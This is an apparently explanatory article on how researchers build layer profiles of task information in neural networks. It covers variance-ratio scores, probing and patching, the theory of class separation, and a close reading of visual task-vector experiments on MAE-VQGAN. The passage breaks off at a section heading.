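# Where in a Network's Depth Task Information Concentrates: Layer Profiles Built from Token-Level Activation Scores

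## What does it mean for a task to sit at a certain depth of a network?

A deep neural network turns an input into an output through a long sequence of similar processing steps called layers. The input may be a sentence or a picture, and the output may be the next word or the name of an object. Between the two, the network holds only lists of numbers, which each layer receives from the previous layer and changes. To find where in this sequence a network handles a task, researchers often draw a layer profile. They score the activity at each place in the network, combine the scores within each layer, and plot one number per layer from the first to the last. They then tend to treat a high point in the curve as the place where the network represents the task, or carries it out. Those are different claims, and understanding how much they can differ requires some knowledge of how the network works.

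### One prompt, followed through a transformer

Suppose a transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all present language models, receives the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Poland →". A capable model continues with "Warsaw". The prompt doesn't state the rule, so the model has to infer it from two pairs, without any change to its weights (the numbers fixed by training). This is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example of a model that produces "Yellow" after "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". In the Poland prompt, the task is the mapping from countries to capitals, which would be the same if the prompt ended with Peru, and the answer is "Warsaw". A network may represent either one without the other.

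The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If every word and symbol here makes one token, the prompt has ten tokens and so ten token positions. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that depends only on the token. The three arrows therefore start with the same vector, apart from a signal that marks their position. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) base a measurement on this fact in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*. They collect occurrences of one word, such as "current", from texts on physics, economics and geography. Any differences between the vectors for these occurrences in later layers must come from the surrounding text. By the same reasoning, if the vector at the last arrow later contains information about capitals, some layer must have added it.

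Each layer updates the vector at every position. The vector that leaves a layer at one position is a hidden state, and Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the attention part of the layer adds, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what the feed-forward part adds. The attention part consists of several parallel heads. Each head assigns a weight to each position, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the hidden state. In this kind of language model, a head can draw only on the current position and those to its left. Only heads move information between positions.

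The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It expands the hidden state into a much longer list, passes every entry through a nonlinear function, and compresses the list again. The entries of the longer list are the neurons, and each active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final arrow into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

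Two experiments show parts of this on capitals. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. They cut links between positions by replacing the activations those links carried with activations from a prompt of random words, to find which links the model needed. Information passed from each country to its capital, and from the capitals and the query country to the last separator, which corresponds to the final arrow. With only those links intact, the model kept less than 60% of its normal accuracy on this task, because it also needed links from one example to the next.

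Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied the end of the process in an older model, GPT2-Medium. They applied the output step after every layer to see which word the hidden state would have produced at that stage. In a question about Poland's capital, the leading word was "Poland" for a while, until one feed-forward update replaced it with "Warsaw". They then ran the model on nonsense text containing "China" and replaced several feed-forward outputs with the vector from that update, which made "Beijing" the leading word. Across all the countries they tried, the right capital came first in only 21.3% of cases.

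### From a grid to a curve

The hidden states form a grid, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. GPT-J, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) use for much of their work in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. The ten-token prompt therefore produces 280 hidden states and 4,480 head outputs, each a vector, plus the neuron activations.

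A token-level activation score reduces the activations at one token position in one layer to a single number. One such score, the variance ratio, compares how much an activation varies across tasks with how much it varies within a task. An aggregation rule combines the scores within each layer into a layer profile, which has one number per layer, or 28 numbers for a 28-layer network. To compare networks of different sizes, researchers often divide the layer number by the total number of layers, so layer 14 of 28 and layer 40 of 80 both have a normalised depth of 0.5.

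Reducing the grid to one score per layer discards most of it, and the aggregation rule determines which information is kept. For example, if the last arrow scores 1 and the nine other positions score 0 in one layer, while all ten positions score 0.2 in another, an average ranks the second layer higher (0.2 against 0.1). A maximum ranks the first layer higher (1 against 0.2), even though the network's activations are the same.

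### Readable, used, computed, stored

The claim that a task is located at layer 12 may mean that an observer can read the task from that layer's activations, that the network uses the task information in them, that the network works out the task at that layer, or that the weights responsible for the task are in that layer. Each of these meanings requires different evidence.

To test whether a task is readable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on the network's activations without changing the network. For the capitals task, they might collect the hidden state at the last arrow from many prompts, some about capitals and others about past tenses or translations, and fit a linear formula that predicts the task from the hidden state. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

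High accuracy means that a layer holds the information in a convenient form, which is a stricter condition than holding it at all. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that no layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. They compare a photograph of a lion with the same file shown as computer code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the picture would let a person on the savannah recognise the danger quickly enough. *Before the Choice* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, where the complete input constrains every later activation and the open question is how the network organises what it received. This argument applies to a layer as a whole. A single position can still gain information, because attention heads bring it in from other positions.

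A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network. A flexible enough probe may learn the task itself, and *Amnesic Probing* (2020) notes that under some conditions probes beat chance even on linguistically meaningless noise. A common precaution, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

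To find out whether a network uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change that activation and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Meng and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which tended to stop the model from giving that answer. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its original value. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures the effect of that state.

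In ablation, researchers delete a component, or set its activation to zero or to an average, and see what the model can no longer do. This shows what a behaviour needs, whereas restoring a state in a damaged run shows what is enough to bring the behaviour back. If ablating a component has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on the information it holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, stresses that networks often hold the same information in several places, so one copy can make up for the loss of another.

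Task information can be readable at a place in a network where the network doesn't use it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did without error. A vision transformer treats small patches of the image as tokens and adds one extra token, from which it produces its output. In the final layers, probes on the patches that contained a shape predicted the total count with more than 90% accuracy. But when Huang and Chang took the activation of such a patch from an image with two shapes and put it into a run on an image with one, the network's output was still "one".

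The grid explains at least part of this. After the last layer, the network computes its answer from the extra token alone, so whatever the patches hold at that point cannot affect the output. Similarly, in a language model, the last layer's hidden state at "France" cannot affect the prediction after the final arrow. The opposite mismatch also occurred at some earlier layers, where patching a shape changed the answer although probes found little about the count there. This is one small network on artificial images, but the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

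*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a related case, in which a language model chose the wrong one of about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the chance rate. The correct answer was therefore often readable from the final layer even though the model gave a different one.

Even when a state is both readable and used at one layer, a different layer may have computed its contents. The update formula is a running sum, so a vector that layer 5 adds remains in the hidden state at layers 6, 7 and 8 unless something cancels it, and a probe or a patch at layer 8 will pick it up. Finding the layer that did the computation requires examining what each layer adds. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state as before but froze the feed-forward parts at that position in their damaged condition.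 At some layers the restored state then no longer brought back the answer, which shows that its effect had depended on later feed-forward parts processing it.

A layer can appear decisive for a task without holding the relevant weights, because a head there may only gather or amplify signals from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the weights directly, using two models of the same design, one of them further trained to follow instructions. It copies the weights of a single head or neuron from the instruction-trained model into the other, keeps the input the same, and measures how far an internal state moves towards that of the instruction-trained model. Because the method finds where two models differ, it reveals little about an ability that both already have.

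*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that changing a model's behaviour by editing the weights at a suspected location does not show that the location was necessary for the change, or that it was the best place to edit.

### From image classifiers to language models

Layer-by-layer probing developed in work on image recognition. Alain and Bengio fitted a linear probe at each of many points in networks such as ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and compared the probes to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. They also faced the problem of aggregation, since early layers of Inception v3 hold a few million numbers per image, too many for a practical probe. They used a random subset of those numbers for Inception v3, and for ResNet-50 they pooled each channel, the output of one filter, over the whole picture.

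Google's language model BERT was then unusually convenient to study with this method. A transformer produces a vector of the same size for every token at every layer, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that this makes it straightforward to probe one layer after another. *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020) lists several such studies from 2019: Tenney and colleagues looked for the layers that handle parts of speech, sentence structure and coreference; Jawahar and colleagues compared surface features with syntax and meaning; and Liu and colleagues measured how well each layer transfers to other tasks.

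Researchers almost immediately questioned what probes prove. *Amnesic Probing* addressed these doubts by removing a property from the hidden states and measuring the damage to the model's predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the property is for the task.

Researchers began applying patching to GPT-style models in 2022, and in 2023 they extended this work from grammar and facts to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Hendel and colleagues found that one hidden state could replace the examples, and called it a task vector. Todd and colleagues built a similar vector by summing the outputs of a few attention heads.

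Researchers still commonly sweep over the layers to find which activations suit a given probe. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes this as the usual method, and as resource-intensive when the model reasons at length. Barez and colleagues consider comparing layers a proper use of probes. They advise researchers to analyse the whole trend across layers as well as the highest accuracy, and say that a probe's success does not show that the model uses what the probe found.

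## How does a score that separates tasks become a profile over layers?

The variance ratio is high when an activation changes with the task but stays roughly the same across prompts for the same task. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024) used this ratio in *Finding Visual Task Vectors* to score each token position and then each layer. They studied MAE-VQGAN, an image model that can infer a task from a single example, but the same calculation works on any transformer's activations.

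### Scoring one position

MAE-VQGAN receives one image divided into quarters. The top two quarters hold an example, such as a photograph of a dog beside a mask that marks which pixels belong to the dog. The bottom left holds a new photograph, the query, and the model must fill in the bottom right. Hojel and colleagues built prompts for four tasks: drawing a mask, brightening a darkened photograph, filling in a blacked-out square, and colouring a grey photograph. They ran the model on these tasks using 100 prompts and queries from a standard image collection, and recorded the output of every attention head at every token.

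They label each position $i = (l, m, k)$, for layer $l$, head $m$ and token $k$. The head's output there is a vector $h^i$ with $d$ entries, and its score is

$$\rho_{token}(i) = \frac{\sum_{e=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}(h^i_{all}[e])}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{e=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}(h^i_{task_j}[e])}$$

The numerator is the variance of each entry of the vector across the pooled prompts from all $n$ tasks, summed over the entries. The denominator is the same sum computed within each task separately, then averaged over the tasks.

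Suppose the head's output is a single number, and there are two tasks with two prompts each. The outputs are 1 and 3 for task A, and 7 and 9 for task B. The task means are 2 and 8, and the variance within each task is 1. The four values together have a mean of 5, and their squared distances from it are 16, 4, 4 and 16, so the total variance is 10. The score is the total variance divided by the average variance within tasks, which is 10 divided by 1, or 10. If the outputs had been 1 and 9 for task A, and 3 and 7 for task B, the total variance would still be 10. But the variances within the tasks would be 16 and 4, which also average 10, so the score would be 1.

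Real head outputs have many entries, and the formula adds up their variances before dividing, so entries that vary a lot dominate the result. If the head in the first example had a second entry with a variance of 99 within each task and the same mean in both, the score would drop from 10 to (10 + 99) / (1 + 99), or 1.09, even though the first entry would separate the tasks as well as before.

### A floor at 1

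When every task contributes the same number of prompts, the score cannot fall below 1. The distance of any value from the overall mean is its distance from its own task's mean plus the distance of that task's mean from the overall mean. If one squares this sum and averages over all prompts, the cross term disappears, because the distances from a task's mean add up to zero within the task. The total variance is then exactly the average variance within tasks, $W$, plus the variance of the task means, $B$:

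$$\rho_{token} = \frac{W + B}{W} = 1 + \frac{B}{W}$$

In the example, the task means 2 and 8 are each 3 away from 5, so $B$ is 9 and the score is 1 + 9/1 = 10. The same argument applies to vectors, since the split holds for each entry.

Analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for comparing the means of several groups, starts from the same split. For $n$ tasks with $r$ prompts each, its test statistic is

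$$F = (\rho_{token} - 1)\,\frac{n(r-1)}{n-1}$$

which gives 18 for the example. $F$ grows with the number of prompts, while the score does not. With four tasks and 100 prompts each, a score of only 1.05 on a single number already gives an $F$ of 6.6, far above what chance would normally produce. A score can therefore differ from 1 beyond reasonable doubt and still mean that the task accounts for very little of what the head does, in this case about 5% of the total variance.

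The published scores do not fit this formula. Hojel and colleagues list scores for six attention heads, ranging from 0.0221 to 2.1663, and four are below 1. In the first version of the paper, they listed eleven heads, nine with scores below 1. Each score combines a head's values over tokens, but neither a sum nor an average of numbers that are all at least 1 can be as low as 0.02.

Small departures from the assumptions would not explain the gap. Some software computes variance by dividing by one less than the number of values, which would lower the minimum score to about 0.99 for four tasks with 100 prompts each. Unequal numbers of prompts can lower it further, because the numerator then gives a rare task little weight while the denominator counts every task equally. Even so, with four tasks, a score of 0.0221 would be possible only if the rarest task supplied fewer than one prompt in 180.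 The published numbers are probably on a different scale from the ratio as printed. They may still rank the heads correctly, but readers cannot use 2.17 to work out how much larger the variance between tasks was than the variance within them.

### From positions to a layer

To get one number per layer, Hojel and colleagues add up the scores of all heads and tokens in it:

$$\rho_{layer}(l) = \sum_{m,k} \rho_{token}(l, m, k)$$

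In MAE-VQGAN, the layer profile covers two parts of the network that process different numbers of tokens. The full image has 14 by 14 patches, or 49 in each quarter, and the model adds one extra token. The first 24 layers, the encoder, process only the three filled quarters and the extra token, 148 tokens in total. The last 8 layers, the decoder, also process 49 placeholder tokens for the missing quarter, bringing the total to 197.

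If every token had the same score, a decoder layer's sum would be 33% larger than an encoder layer's because it has more tokens. The floor makes this worse, since positions with no task information still add 1 each. With 16 heads per layer, an encoder layer with no task information would get 2,368 and a decoder layer with none would get 3,152. An encoder layer would need an average token score of 1.33 to match that decoder layer.

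The jump also depends on which tokens are summed. In the first version of the paper, Hojel and colleagues say they consider only the extra token, the query and the output, because they want to steer the model without giving it an example. By that count, an encoder layer has 50 tokens and a decoder layer has 99, so if all tokens had equal scores, the decoder layer's sum would be nearly twice as large.

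Dividing each sum by the number of head-token pairs in the layer removes this effect. A comparison between encoder and decoder would still mix different kinds of token, because the decoder's average includes the output quarter and the encoder's cannot. Averaging over only the tokens that both parts share would avoid that, but it would leave out the output tokens, where the model builds its answer.

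A few extreme positions can distort a profile whether the scores are summed or averaged, because the score has no upper limit and becomes very large when the variance within tasks is close to zero. A position where $B$ is 1 and $W$ is 0.01 scores 101, as much as 101 uninformative positions together. One remedy is to use the share of the total variance that lies between tasks, $B/(W+B)$, which equals $1 - 1/\rho_{token}$ and cannot exceed 1. On that scale, the extreme position scores 0.99 and the head in the worked example scores 0.9.

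A head's score also does not reflect how strongly the head acts on the network. Multiplying its output by ten multiplies both variances by a hundred and leaves the score unchanged. A head that adds almost nothing to the hidden state can therefore raise the layer's score as much as one that changes it greatly.

### Classes before tasks

Long before anyone scored tasks in this way, researchers measured how well the layers of a classifier separate its classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks. The arithmetic is nearly the same, with classes in place of tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, use the ratio the other way up. They divide the variance within classes by the variance between them, and call the result $C_l$:

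$$C_l = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W^l)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B^l)}$$

The two matrices are the within-class and between-class covariances of layer $l$'s output, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, sums the variances of the output's entries. With equally large classes, the variance-ratio score of the same vectors would be $1 + 1/C_l$, so the score rises as $C_l$ falls. In the worked example, $C = 1/9$.

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, introduced the generalised discrimination value, a measure based on distances. They first rescale each neuron's activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Then they subtract the average distance between points of different classes from the average distance between points of the same class, and divide the difference by the square root of the number of neurons. The value is 0 when the labels are random and −1 when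 the classes separate perfectly. For the four numbers in the worked example, it is −0.63.

Rescaling each neuron keeps one highly variable entry from dominating the others, as it did in the two-entry example above. Dividing by the square root of the number of neurons lets us compare layers of different widths on one curve. Schilling and colleagues trained 15-layer networks in two shapes, one with 256 neurons in every layer and one that narrowed from 256 to 116, and the curves were almost the same.

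For one simple kind of network, mathematicians can derive the shape of the curve. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, with no nonlinear function in between. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, $C_l$ shrinks by about the same factor at every layer, which makes it a straight line on a logarithmic plot. The factor is roughly

$$\frac{C_{l+1}}{C_l} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}}$$

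where $L$ is the number of layers, $n$ is now the number of training examples per class, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that depends on how training started.

The formula follows from how each matrix scales different directions in the data. To map inputs to labels, the network has to stretch the few directions that distinguish the classes by a total factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. The theorem assumes that every layer stretches them equally, so each one multiplies the variance between classes by about $n^{1/L}$. Each matrix also shrinks nearly all other directions by a factor of $\varepsilon$, which multiplies the variance within classes by $\varepsilon^2$. With six layers, 64 examples per class and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $C_l$ would fall to about 4.5% of its previous value at each layer.

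The assumptions are strong. The training inputs must be nearly at right angles to one another, with at least as many dimensions as examples, and training must reach one particular solution among infinitely many. Wang and colleagues show that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches that solution in a restricted case, and they report similar curves in experiments with nonlinear networks.

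In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, an earlier version of the theory, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved only an upper limit on the factor. They then trained networks of 6, 8 and 10 layers, with and without nonlinear functions, on five classes of synthetic data and found a roughly straight line on the logarithmic plot. They used $\varepsilon = 0.5$, while the theorem requires less than 0.4 for five classes, so the pattern evidently extends beyond the conditions under which anyone has proved it.

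This even spread is not universal, though. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that how evenly the layers of a nonlinear network contribute to separation depends on how nonlinear the network is and how much noise there is in training. With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the even spread disappears and the curve bends. Changing the learning rate, the batch size or the amount of dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) has the same kind of effect as adding noise to the data. Training two networks of the same design with different settings could therefore give them differently shaped profiles.

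Harder data can also delay the rise in separation. Schilling and colleagues found that their measure improved from the first layer for handwritten digits. It did not improve over the first two layers for pictures of clothing, or over the first five for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They suggest that the network has to recombine the data before it can separate the classes. Networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers trained on CIFAR-10 all followed the same curve from the input onwards, so a given degree of separation appeared at the same layer number rather than the same normalised depth.

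### Why a rising curve is weak evidence

A classifier trained on labels usually picks the class with a final linear step, which works best when each class forms a tight cluster far from the others. Training therefore favors weights that produce such clusters by the last layer. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) describes two ways a layer can help. It can move the class means apart, and the paper shows that the rectifier, a common nonlinear function, can do this. It can also pull each class towards its mean, for which the paper uses a function that shrinks all values towards zero.

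They measured the effect with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which also compares variance between classes with variance within them, but first rescales every direction by its spread within classes. One trained rectifying layer raised this ratio from 19 to 68 on handwritten digits, while the error of a linear classifier fell from 7.4% to 1.3%. On CIFAR-10, the ratio rose from 6.7 to 15 and the error fell from 60.5% to 28.1%.

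Since each layer starts from the separation that earlier layers have achieved, the variance-ratio score over the classes should generally rise with depth and peak near the end, whether the classes are cats and dogs, digits or types of clothing. A late peak in a classifier thus mostly results from how people train it, and is little reason to think that the last layers do the difficult part of the work.

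The score can keep rising after the classes have become fully readable. Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with three nonlinear layers followed by five linear ones. Linear probes could already classify the training images almost perfectly from the output of the early layers, yet the linear layers kept compressing the classes. Zarka and colleagues point out that a linear layer cannot make classes easier for a linear classifier to separate. The five linear layers instead changed how much other variation remained alongside the class information. Over those layers, a variance-ratio profile would climb steeply while a curve of probe accuracy would stay nearly flat.

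A network can also separate classes without being trained to do so. Schilling and colleagues applied their measure to a deep belief network, an older design that learns to model its inputs without labels, and trained it on handwritten digits. The digit classes grew more separate over about 30 layers, then slowly less so. They also generated 10,000 artificial data sets with an average discrimination value of −0.115. Multiplying the data by ten and passing them through a fixed S-shaped function, with no learning, improved the average by 0.031. Applying random matrices instead made separation slightly worse on average.

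It is unclear how much of this applies to tasks, because a classifier has to output the class, whereas MAE-VQGAN has to output a picture and a language model has to output a word. "Warsaw" and "Lima" are different answers to prompts for the same task, so activations in the layers that prepare the answer must differ between those prompts. This raises $W$ and could lower the score towards the end of the network. Answers may also differ systematically between tasks, as black-and-white masks differ from colour photographs, which would raise the score. The theory of classifiers doesn't settle which effect is larger, so the profile of a task learned from examples could rise, fall or peak in the middle.

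### Chance and colour

Even when activations are unrelated to the task, the task means differ a little by chance, which pushes the score slightly above 1. To estimate this excess, one can keep the recorded activations, shuffle the task labels, recompute the whole profile, and repeat this many times. For $n$ tasks and $N$ prompts in total, the shuffled score should average about $1 + (n-1)/(N-n)$, which is 1.008 for four tasks with 100 prompts each but 1.19 with only five prompts each.

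The worked example is too small to pass this test. There are only three ways to split its four numbers into two pairs, with scores of 10, 1.11 and 1, so a random labelling has a one-in-three chance of scoring 10. To test a claim about the peak, it makes sense to record the highest layer score in each shuffled profile, because the highest of 32 noisy numbers will tend to exceed their average.

The score's main weakness is that tasks often differ in appearance, and shuffling the task labels does not correct for this. Hojel and colleagues give colour as an example. If one task involves masks and another natural photographs, an activation that tracks the colours in an image will vary between the tasks but stay similar within each. Shuffling breaks the link between task and colour along with every other link, so a colour detector would score above the shuffled baseline as easily as a true representation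 of the task. Because of this weakness, Hojel and colleagues use the score mainly to build intuition, and rely on interventions in the network to find the activations that steer it.

Hojel and colleagues created the inputs for the brightening task by halving the brightness of ordinary photographs. Suppose ordinary patches have a mean brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so that the darkened ones have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then $B$ is 0.0156 and $W$ is 0.025, and an activation that only copies the brightness of its own patch scores 1.6 before the network has used the example.

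A partial check is to compute the same score on the input patches and see how far the layers' scores exceed it. A stricter check is to compare tasks whose queries look alike, such as drawing a mask for an ordinary photograph and copying the photograph unchanged. Any systematic difference between these two tasks at the query tokens has to come from the example, through the attention heads. That difference might still reflect only that the example contained a black-and-white picture.

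## What did the variance score find in an image model?

Hojel and colleagues looked for activations in MAE-VQGAN that could replace the example in a prompt, and they used the variance ratio as a first guide to where these might be. The model's developers trained it to restore hidden patches in figures from computer vision papers, which consist of several smaller pictures. The model predicts an entry from a fixed visual codebook for each missing patch, and, as *PromptHub* (2026) describes, a separate decoder turns these entries into pixels. A two-by-two prompt with an empty corner is therefore much like a training figure with hidden patches.

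MAE-VQGAN is a weak model by 2026 standards, but it does respond to its example. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (Halady, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of this kind on 14 datasets. On segmentation (marking which pixels belong to what), only MAE-VQGAN and one other model ever did better than a program that copied the example's mask. The other four used the colours from their training instead of the example's.

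### A few heads stand out

The highest score among the model's 512 heads is 2.17, for head 3 in layer 26, the second layer of the decoder. Next are two heads in layer 11, with 1.08 and 0.98, and one in layer 22, with 0.94. Four heads that Hojel and colleagues picked at random scored between 0.12 and 0.33. The lowest three they list, all below 0.03, are two heads in layer 2 and one in layer 27.

They then used the silhouette score to check whether the outputs of high-scoring heads cluster by task. For each data point, this score is the average distance to points of the nearest other task minus the average distance to points of its own task, divided by the larger of the two distances. It ranges from −1 to 1. The top head scored 0.36 and the bottom one −0.05. The two scores rank all eleven heads in the same order, except for one swapped pair of neighbours.

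This agreement is partly expected, because both measures compare the spread within tasks to the distance between them. It still suggests that the published variance scores rank heads correctly, despite their odd scale. A silhouette of 0.36 is moderate, and would result if every point were about 1.6 times as far from the nearest other task as from its own. In a two-dimensional map of the top head's outputs, the tasks form clearly separate groups. The outputs of the low-scoring head in layer 27 instead form many small groups, which Hojel and colleagues suspect reflect the content of the images.

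The listed heads give little support for treating whole layers as the unit of analysis. Layer 11 contains two of the three highest scores but also a head with 0.12, and the highest and third-lowest heads are in neighbouring layers. The paper has no table of the 32 layer sums, so it doesn't show where the layer profile peaks. Readers can't infer the peak from the highest-scoring heads either, because a layer with one head at 2.17 and fifteen at 0.12 would have a sum of about 4.0, while a layer with sixteen heads at 0.33 would have 5.3.

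For individual heads, Hojel and colleagues also plotted each token's score at its position in the image. Scores varied widely within a head, but tokens from the same quarter of the image tended to score similarly. A head that treats the example and the query differently would produce this pattern, but so would a head that responds to appearance, since the quarters look different from one another in each task.

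### Taking the example away

To test whether any of these activations can steer the model, Hojel and colleagues removed the example and left only the query in the bottom left quarter. Without an example, little in the prompt indicates the task, although a grey or darkened query gives a hint. They then replaced some of the head outputs with averages for one task, computed from complete prompts. If the model then performs the task, the averages have supplied the information that the example normally would.

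Choosing which outputs to replace is difficult. Hojel and colleagues grouped each head's tokens into the extra token, the query quarter and, in the decoder only, the output quarter. This gives 768 on/off switches in the encoder and 384 in the decoder, far too many to try every combination.

The layer score limits a greedy random search to the 17 layers, out of 32, with the highest sums. The search first tries 100 random settings with about 30% of the switches on, and begins with the one that works best on ten training images. It then goes through the layers from the highest score to the lowest, flipping switches one at a time and keeping the best flip in each layer if it improves the result. It ends when a full pass changes nothing, or after 10,000 steps. The number 17 came from trying values from 14 to 20 on segmentation, so it isn't a count of the layers that handle tasks.

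The table shows the results on new images. Segmentation is scored by overlap, which is the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the area covered by either, so higher is better. The other columns show squared error, so lower is better. "Low light" is the brightening task.

| Replaced outputs | Segmentation | Low light | Colouring | Filling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model with one example) | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
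| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |
| Highest-scoring positions | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |
| Positions with the largest individual effects | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Greedy search in 17 random layers | 0.090 | 1.825 | 0.568 | 0.875 |
| Greedy search in the 17 top-scoring layers | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| REINFORCE search in all layers | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |

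On segmentation, the search in the top-scoring layers comes close to the original model's performance, while the same search in random layers fails. The top-scoring layers also do much better than random layers on low light and clearly better on filling in. For colouring, the choice of layers makes almost no difference (0.555 against 0.568), and even the random layers beat the original model.

A likely reason is that colouring needs little help from the example. If the model copies a grey photograph, the brightness of every pixel is already about right and the error is small, whereas copying a darkened photograph leaves every pixel too dark. Copying can even score better than a model's output. In *Beyond Model Size* (Khatri, Landgraf and colleagues, 2026), returning a rainy photograph unchanged on a rain-removal task gave a squared error of 0.016, compared with 0.030 for MAE-VQGAN's output.

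The layer score is probably less useful than the segmentation result suggests. Choosing positions at random, without a search, gave 0.170, nearly twice the result of the search in random layers, so that set of layers may have been an unlucky draw. Hojel and colleagues report how much the results vary between four groups of test images, but not between different random sets of layers.

The two sets may also differ in how many decoder layers they contain. Seventeen random layers include about four from the decoder on average, and summing over tokens favours decoder layers. When Hojel and colleagues restricted the greedy search to the eight decoder layers, it averaged 0.26 on segmentation. Much of the advantage over random layers could come from including more decoder layers, even if the score doesn't identify task-specific ones. The decoder may not explain the whole advantage, since a search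 restricted to the encoder, also with 17 layers, still reached 0.19. A fairer control would choose layers at random but match the number from the encoder and the decoder.

### The highest scores fail on their own

Replacing the outputs with the highest scores, without any search, did not work, which suggests that a high score does not mark the activations that control the task. With the same number of replacements, the highest-scoring positions gave 0.150 on segmentation, slightly below the 0.170 from random positions. On low light, their error was 4.875, compared with 3.000 for random positions and 0.685 for the original model, and they did worse than random positions in all four groups of test images. The order was the same for colouring and filling in.

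Hojel and colleagues think the model also needs other information from an example, such as how the grid is arranged and which quarter is the output. The activations that hold this information would be much the same in every task, so they would get low scores. Replacing only the high-scoring outputs would then give the model information about the task but not about where to put the result.

This explanation is plausible but can't be complete, because random positions weren't chosen for layout information either, and they did less damage. One reason may be that some high-scoring heads merely detect colour. Replacing an output with an average also removes information about the particular photograph that the model needs to draw the result. The greedy search avoids some of this damage because it tests every flip on real images and can reject a high-scoring position that does harm.

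Hojel and colleagues also replaced each output on its own, measured how much this improved the result on ten images, and then replaced the top 25% together. This gave 0.230 on segmentation, better than choosing outputs by the variance score but well below the greedy search. The outputs that help most individually are evidently not the best combination.

### Searching for the whole set at once

The best results came from a search using REINFORCE, a standard trial-and-error learning algorithm, rather than the variance score. The search gives each switch its own probability of being on. In each round, Hojel and colleagues drew 32 random settings for each of ten images, ran the model with each setting, and adjusted the probabilities so that settings with low error became more likely. After 600 rounds, or 192,000 runs of the model, they had a set of positions for one task.

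With these replacements and no example, the model did better on all four tasks than it had with an example. The gain on segmentation is small (0.353 against 0.338), given that results vary by about 0.03 between groups of test images. The other gains are larger, and the error on low light fell by a third. But the comparison is uneven, because the original model received one example, while the search used ten images with known answers and averages from many more prompts. For three of the tasks, the search also minimised the squared error that the table reports. Hojel and colleagues note that some outputs look muted or blurry, and suggest that optimising for squared error may be the cause.

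They also looked for a single set of positions that would work for every task, with only the inserted averages changing. This shared set scored 0.325 on segmentation and 0.558 on filling in, both close to the original model's scores, and beat the original model on the other two tasks. Largely the same positions can therefore carry instructions for different tasks, at least when the tasks are as similar as these.

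The choice of tokens within a head matters a lot. Switching each quarter of a head's tokens separately gave 0.338 on segmentation, compared with 0.245 for switching them all together, and the gap was even larger on the other three tasks. Switching tokens individually gave results similar to switching quarters. A score for a whole head or layer doesn't show this difference between tokens.

The outcome also depends on how hard the search is. In the greedy version, replacing layers worked better than replacing heads, even though any choice of layers is also a possible choice of heads. Hojel and colleagues attribute this to the number of switches, 32 for layers and 512 for heads. A poor result can therefore mean that the search missed a good set.

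### Is the task spread through the network?

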